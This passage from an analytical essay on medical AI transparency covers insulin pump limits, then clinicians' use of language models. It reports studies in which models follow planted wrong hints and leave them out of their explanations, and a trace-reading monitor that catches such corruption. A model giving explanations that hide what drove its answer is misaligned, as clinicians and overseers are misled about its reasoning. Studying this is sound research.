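Frequent measurement also lets the doctor check how well a device works for a particular patient, instead of relying on an overall accuracy figure. After a month of automated insulin delivery, she has thousands of the patient's own glucose readings. If the device suits most people but not this patient, the readings will show it, and she can change the settings. She has no such record for the 71-year-old, who may have sepsis only once.

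### Wrong actions within the limits

A limit on the size of a device's actions doesn't prevent wrong actions that fall within the limit. Falsely high glucose readings can cause such actions. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), manufacturers must show that more than 99% of readings above 180 mg/dL are within 40% of the true value. Most readings have to be much closer, but a patient whose glucose is 135 mg/dL could occasionally get a reading of 189.

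Suppose this happens to the patient for whom one unit lowers glucose by 40, and the software predicts that her glucose will stay at 189. It delivers 0.6 × (189 − 110) / 40, or about 1.2 units. She needed no correction, but the 60% rule keeps the dose small enough that her glucose falls only to about 88, which is safe, even though nobody has detected the error.

Now suppose she has just been for a long run, and insulin works twice as strongly as usual. The same dose, still within every limit, lowers her glucose by about 95, to a dangerous 40. The pump can stop giving insulin when the readings fall, but it can't remove what it has already given, and a sensor that reads too high will delay the alarm. Control-IQ has an exercise setting, but she has to remember to turn it on. Otherwise the software has no information about the run, just as the sepsis alert has none about beta blockers.

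Brain stimulators can make similar mistakes. The study of eight patients lists "artifact-related maladaptation" among the difficulties of programming them, meaning that the device adapted to electrical interference instead of the intended brain signal. The current may be wrong for the patient even when it stays within the clinician's range. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports the FDA's warning that incorrect dose calculations can occur despite its requirements.

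Explaining each dose would rarely prevent these errors, since the patient may be asleep and the next dose may follow within minutes. A second sensor, a check for implausible changes or an alarm would be more useful. Afterwards, an engineer can use the log to find out whether the sensor, the settings or the algorithm caused the error.

### How far the example carries

These devices show that clinicians can responsibly use a system without examining each output, but they are weaker evidence that nobody needs to understand the processing. The insulin trial with 36 adults used model predictive control, in which software chooses doses using an engineer-built model of how glucose responds to insulin. The dual-threshold stimulator follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence. IDx-DR uses neural networks, but the FDA still required a full description of its algorithms, and its separate detectors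 look for signs that eye specialists already recognise.

Hospitals could give ordinary decision support some of the same protections, such as blocking the sepsis alert in intensive care or when an essential blood test is missing. They could also require staff to assess any patient without a score, as clinics must do after a failed retinopathy test.

Sepsis can progress quickly, and the doctor doesn't get a reading every few minutes that shows whether her decision was right. A missed infection may not become obvious until the patient's blood pressure collapses. If a patient flagged for sepsis by the AI system gets antibiotics and recovers, the doctor may never learn whether the flag was correct, because a patient with a mild viral illness would have recovered too.

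## Language models used by clinicians

Unlike an insulin pump, which does one job within limits engineers set in advance, a general-purpose language model can do many. A doctor can type the 71-year-old's symptoms and test results into ChatGPT and ask what is wrong with her, then use the same program to summarise a chart or draft a letter. To make such a model, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it to give useful answers.

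Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues report in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) that many clinicians already consult language models, and that hospitals are piloting them for administrative work, decision support and patient education. At the first of the Geneva workshops run by Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 24 of 29 participants had used AI at work, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The participants had applied to take part, so they may use AI more than their colleagues.

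### Inputs, limits and training history

Most of a Model Facts label would be hard to fill in for ChatGPT. The sepsis alert uses a fixed list of measurements, whereas a language model accepts whatever the doctor types, and she may forget to mention that the patient takes beta blockers. Some products also give the model notes from the patient's record or documents found by a search. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. A doctor who doesn't know which notes the model received can't check them for such a mistake.

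A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of the kinds of patients it suits. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he had seen models give recommendations for patients whose context was missing from the models' training, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case.

Developers generally keep their training data secret, so a doctor can't compare her patient with the people in it. Researchers also can't rule out that the data included their test questions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using new questions based on skin case reports that became public after the models' training had ended. GPT-5 answered 77% of the new questions correctly, compared with 93% of older exam questions. The new questions required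 a written answer instead of a choice from a list, so memorised questions can explain only part of the gap, if any.

Versions also change quickly. The studies described below used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. A hospital can keep the same version by running an open-weight model, one whose learned values the developer has published, on its own computers. Chanda and colleagues consider this necessary for routine care with identifiable patient data. The open-weight model may be less accurate. When they added a search of medical texts, the open-weight Llama 4 answered 62% of the new questions correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

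### Reasons that look like processing

A language model can write out its reasons, which a sepsis alert can't. Many models produce a long working text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before a shorter response for the user. For the 71-year-old, this text might cite her fever and cough as evidence of a chest infection, and her confusion and raised lactate as evidence of sepsis. It seems to provide the access to processing that is required under the full-visibility position.

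Researchers often treat a language model's chain of thought as an account of how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, 35 of them about medical AI. In 14 of those 35, the central claims would fail if the text didn't reflect what the model had computed.

But the text is another output, and it may leave out much of the computation, because a model processes information along many routes at once and a written argument follows only one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough, memorised sum with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

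A faithful explanation can leave out some of the calculation, but Barez and colleagues require it to include all the important factors and correctly describe how they fit together. A doctor would therefore need to know whether the answer depended on something the explanation omitted.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test for such omissions without seeing inside the model:

1. They ask a question and record the answer.
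2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model now gives the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the written explanation mentions the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 100 medical exam questions, adding hints as direct as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

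Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 questions and more realistic hints. One kind was a made-up clinical fact supporting a wrong option, and the other merely asserted that the option was correct. The table shows how often each model chose that option and, in a subset of 1,153 questions, how often its response didn't mention the hint.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false fact | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response left out the false fact | Response left out the assertion |
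|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open-weight) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open-weight) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

Leaving out a hint is harmless if the hint had no effect. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 2% of the responses that omitted the false fact and in 61% of those that omitted the bare assertion. So about 53% of all its responses to a bare assertion (0.87 × 0.61) gave the wrong option and left out the assertion it came from.

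A hint attributed to an authority raised how often GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. A junior doctor who types that her consultant suspects a urinary infection may therefore get the consultant's opinion back with new reasons for it, and mistake this for independent support.

### Reading the full trace

The reasoning traces mentioned the hint much more often than the responses did. In the two open-weight models, the traces left it out only 2% to 19% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for answers that a hint had corrupted. It caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones when it read an open-weight model's traces with guidance on what to look for. It caught at most 32% from responses alone.

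If hints corrupted 50 of 1,000 answers, the monitor would catch 39 of them by reading the traces and raise about 48 false alarms, so 45% of its flags would be correct. With the same false-alarm rate, it would catch at most 16 by reading the responses instead, and at most 25% of its flags would be correct. This is evidence for giving someone access to more of what the model produces. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital that uses one can't run this check.

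A trace may also be useful even if it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with hints wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. They found that models given more room to write mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

Another of Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments supports the distinction. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace short, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The model still often reached the hinted answer, so the written steps had helped produce it. A doctor reading such a trace would see reasoning that led to the answer, but she wouldn't learn why it went in that direction.

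### Removing the facts behind a step

A different test checks whether the answer depends on the facts in the explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the part of the question that supported each reasoning step, then blanked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the explanations were often made up afterwards.

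The result is less damning than it sounds. One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, who has repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A specialist might cite the silver hair in her diagnosis. She would probably have reached the same diagnosis from the other signs without it, but that wouldn't mean she had lied about using it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can miss the combined effect of several.

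They also found that removals corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers they spoiled. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell by two percentage points. The hint results are therefore better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removal results. Doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending such tests to free-text lists of possible diagnoses.

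A doctor can't rule out faulty reasoning by asking a model twice or consulting several models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 exam questions, reports that consistent answers and agreement between models can hide faulty reasoning. It compares such a model to a student who has memorised that elderly people with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student would do well in an exam, but might diagnose the 71-year-old with delirium without looking for the infection causing it.

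### Decisions with written reasoning

An unfaithful explanation could still help a doctor if it contains claims she can check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

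The benefit of the written reasoning came partly from GPT-4 being more accurate when it produced it. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave the short answer. The benefit was no longer significant in cases where all the outputs were equally right or wrong, but an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong outputs don't clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists chose the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and its top suggestion was wrong, they chose that suggestion 80% of the time. The reasoning may have helped physicians mainly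 by giving them more correct answers and making those answers easier to accept.

Doctors seem to judge an answer by its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a tool-using model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts. In 49 of those cases, they did not rank the model's final output first. Judging answers this way is sensible if the reasoning reflects how the model reached them, but otherwise doctors may discard some good answers.

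### Citations as something to check

Some tools search medical texts and cite passages to support their answers. A doctor can check a claim against the cited source, but the citation doesn't show how the model reached the claim. The model might have given the same answer without the passage. For many purposes this doesn't matter. For example, a trial that supports an operation would still give a patient and her doctor a medical reason for surgery, however the model reached its answer.

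Chanda and colleagues tested this kind of help with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions and saw the answers from a tool called CORA, with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the physicians could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

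They judged that only 60.6% of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, although 80.2% of the answers had at least one supporting passage. Chanda and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models' medical citations often failed to support the claims, or even contradicted them. Checking was worthwhile, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a passage supported its answer and 65.8% when none did. But the physicians' judgement could also mislead them:

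| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the drug suits the patient.

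The 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment also doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who was unsure of her answer might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change her answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the sources.

The physicians had to rate every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. On a ward, a doctor might see that there is a citation without reading it. She may not have time to check it if it links to a 60-page guideline instead of a paragraph.

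### Qazi's trial of trained doctors

Doctors might catch more errors if they knew more about language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

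The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

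Reviewers scored the diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing each physician's group. Physicians averaged 84.9% with normal recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, physicians given the flawed set would have lost about 28 points on each. Their leading diagnosis was also correct less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points.

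The training didn't fully protect the physicians from errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). These additions helped without showing physicians how ChatGPT had reached its recommendations.

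It might help less with ordinary mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so nothing made the other models likely to share them. But models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

A doctor's review also doesn't always improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors working with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that requiring a doctor to approve each answer will catch the model's remaining errors.

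### What each position would require

Someone who holds the limited-visibility position could not accept a general chatbot as it stands and would need a narrower product, such as a tool that answers questions about antibiotics for adults on general wards. The developer would have to lock the version, test it on that task and test it again after every update. The doctor would have to see every note and document that the tool gave the model. Chanda and colleagues would also want accuracy figures for cases where the doctor and the tool disagree, especially those where the tool is wrong.

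Training history would remain a problem, because the developer of the antibiotic tool may have bought the underlying model from a company that won't describe its data. The developer could still give the date when training ended, describe any medical data it added, and test the tool on later cases. If that is enough, clinicians mostly don't need the training history, and the position is close to Holm's Validation View.

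A strict full-visibility position rules out today's language models, because nobody can follow the calculation behind an answer. Barez and colleagues discuss research on models with fewer internal connections, which are easier to follow but would have to be impractically large to perform as well as ordinary ones. A less strict version could accept the full reasoning trace if the developer had tested its faithfulness on similar clinical questions and published the results. Someone would still have to show that doctors who read the trace reject more wrong answers.

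People on either side of this question can accept a doctor using a language model only to find a source. If the model leads her to the paragraph on treating sepsis in people with a penicillin allergy, she can read that paragraph and act on it, so how the model found it matters little. She still won't know whether the model missed a more relevant paragraph, so the hospital would need to measure how often that happens.
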